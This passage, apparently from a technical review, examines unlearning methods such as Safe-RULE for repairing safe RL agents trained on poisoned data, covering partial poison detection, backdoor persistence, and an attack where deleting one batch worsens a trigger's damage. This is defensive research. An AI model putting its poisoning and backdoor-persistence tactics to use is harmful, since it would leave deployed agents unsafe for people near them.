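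Some results for Safe-RULE and the original TrajDeleter are identical to one decimal place, which is unlikely for separate repairs. For example, with 5% Min Reward poison on PointGoal, BCQ-Lag has a cost of 9.4 and a reward of 9.1 after either method. A copying error may have affected the comparison.

### Time saved

Safe-RULE took 5.5 minutes with CPQ on PointGoal, compared with 132 minutes for retraining, 3.6 for fine-tuning and 3.1 for the original TrajDeleter. Across the four tasks, it was 24 to 35 times faster than retraining. The study trained its clean policies for ten million steps and its poisoned policies for one million. If the 132 minutes refer to a ten-million-step run, retraining for one million steps might take only about 13 minutes.

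If a robot could hurt someone, retraining it without the poisoned data is worth two hours of computing, because this removes the poison's influence completely. Unlearning is more attractive if retraining takes weeks, or if an unsafe policy must stay in service until it finishes.

### When the owner finds only part of the poison

Safe-RULE assumes that the owner already knows exactly which records are poisoned, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation. Retraining and fine-tuning depend on the same assumption, because any poison the owner misses stays in the keep set.

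In the yard dataset, 50 false crossings outnumbered the 30 genuine ones on the short route. If the owner finds and deletes 40 of the 50, the recorded mean cost of the short route rises to $30 \cdot 40/40 = 30$, and the retrained robot takes that route in 80% of episodes, at a true average cost of 33. Even with 45 deleted, the true average cost is 28.9, still above the limit of 25. Deleting all 80 short-route crossings, genuine and false, would be safer. A learner that stays within the remaining data would then always take the detour, giving up some reward.

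Goel and colleagues measured the effect of missed poison in image classifiers, with a trigger in 1% of the training images. Retraining did not reduce the trigger's effect at all until they had identified at least 80% of the poisoned images. Another method, selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the network weights that matter much more to the identified poison than to the other data. It removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, but lowered accuracy on other images by about nine percentage points on one dataset. Schoepf and Foster (2024) modified this method in *Potion* and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

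Dampening failed completely when the attack only swapped the labels of two classes, apparently because no small group of weights caused the errors. False cost labels may resemble swapped labels more than they resemble a visible trigger, so the method's success with triggers is weak evidence that it would repair a poisoned safe agent.

Partial deletion can also make an attack worse. In *UBA-ORL*, which attacks ordinary offline agents, the attacker contributes one batch that pairs a trigger with bad actions and another that pairs it with good ones. Deleting only the second batch and retraining increased the damage the trigger caused in all six settings.

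### Repairing a triggered backdoor

Jiang and colleagues tested Safe-RULE on mislabelled trajectories without triggers, so its effect on backdoors is unknown. The actor's forget term is a reason to doubt that Safe-RULE would remove them. If an attacker plants a backdoor through the dataset, triggered observations appear only in the forget set. The keep loss then never directly trains the agent's response to the trigger, while the forget loss favours actions that the critic rates as unsafe.

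If the critic has correctly learned that the planted action has a cost above $\kappa + \sigma$, a policy that still takes this action whenever the trigger is present has no forgetting gap. The weight then falls to its minimum, and the method treats the forgetting as complete. Safe behaviour might carry over from similar clean states to triggered ones, but the losses do not require it. The COptiDICE version is more promising because it lowers the probability of the planted action itself.

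Other unlearning methods may also fail even when all the poisoned data has been identified. *Position* (2026) cites 2025 work by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour the poison had induced, even though the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned samples. A test for safe agents would need to run the repaired policy with and without the trigger, and compare its cost in each condition with that of a policy retrained on the keep set.
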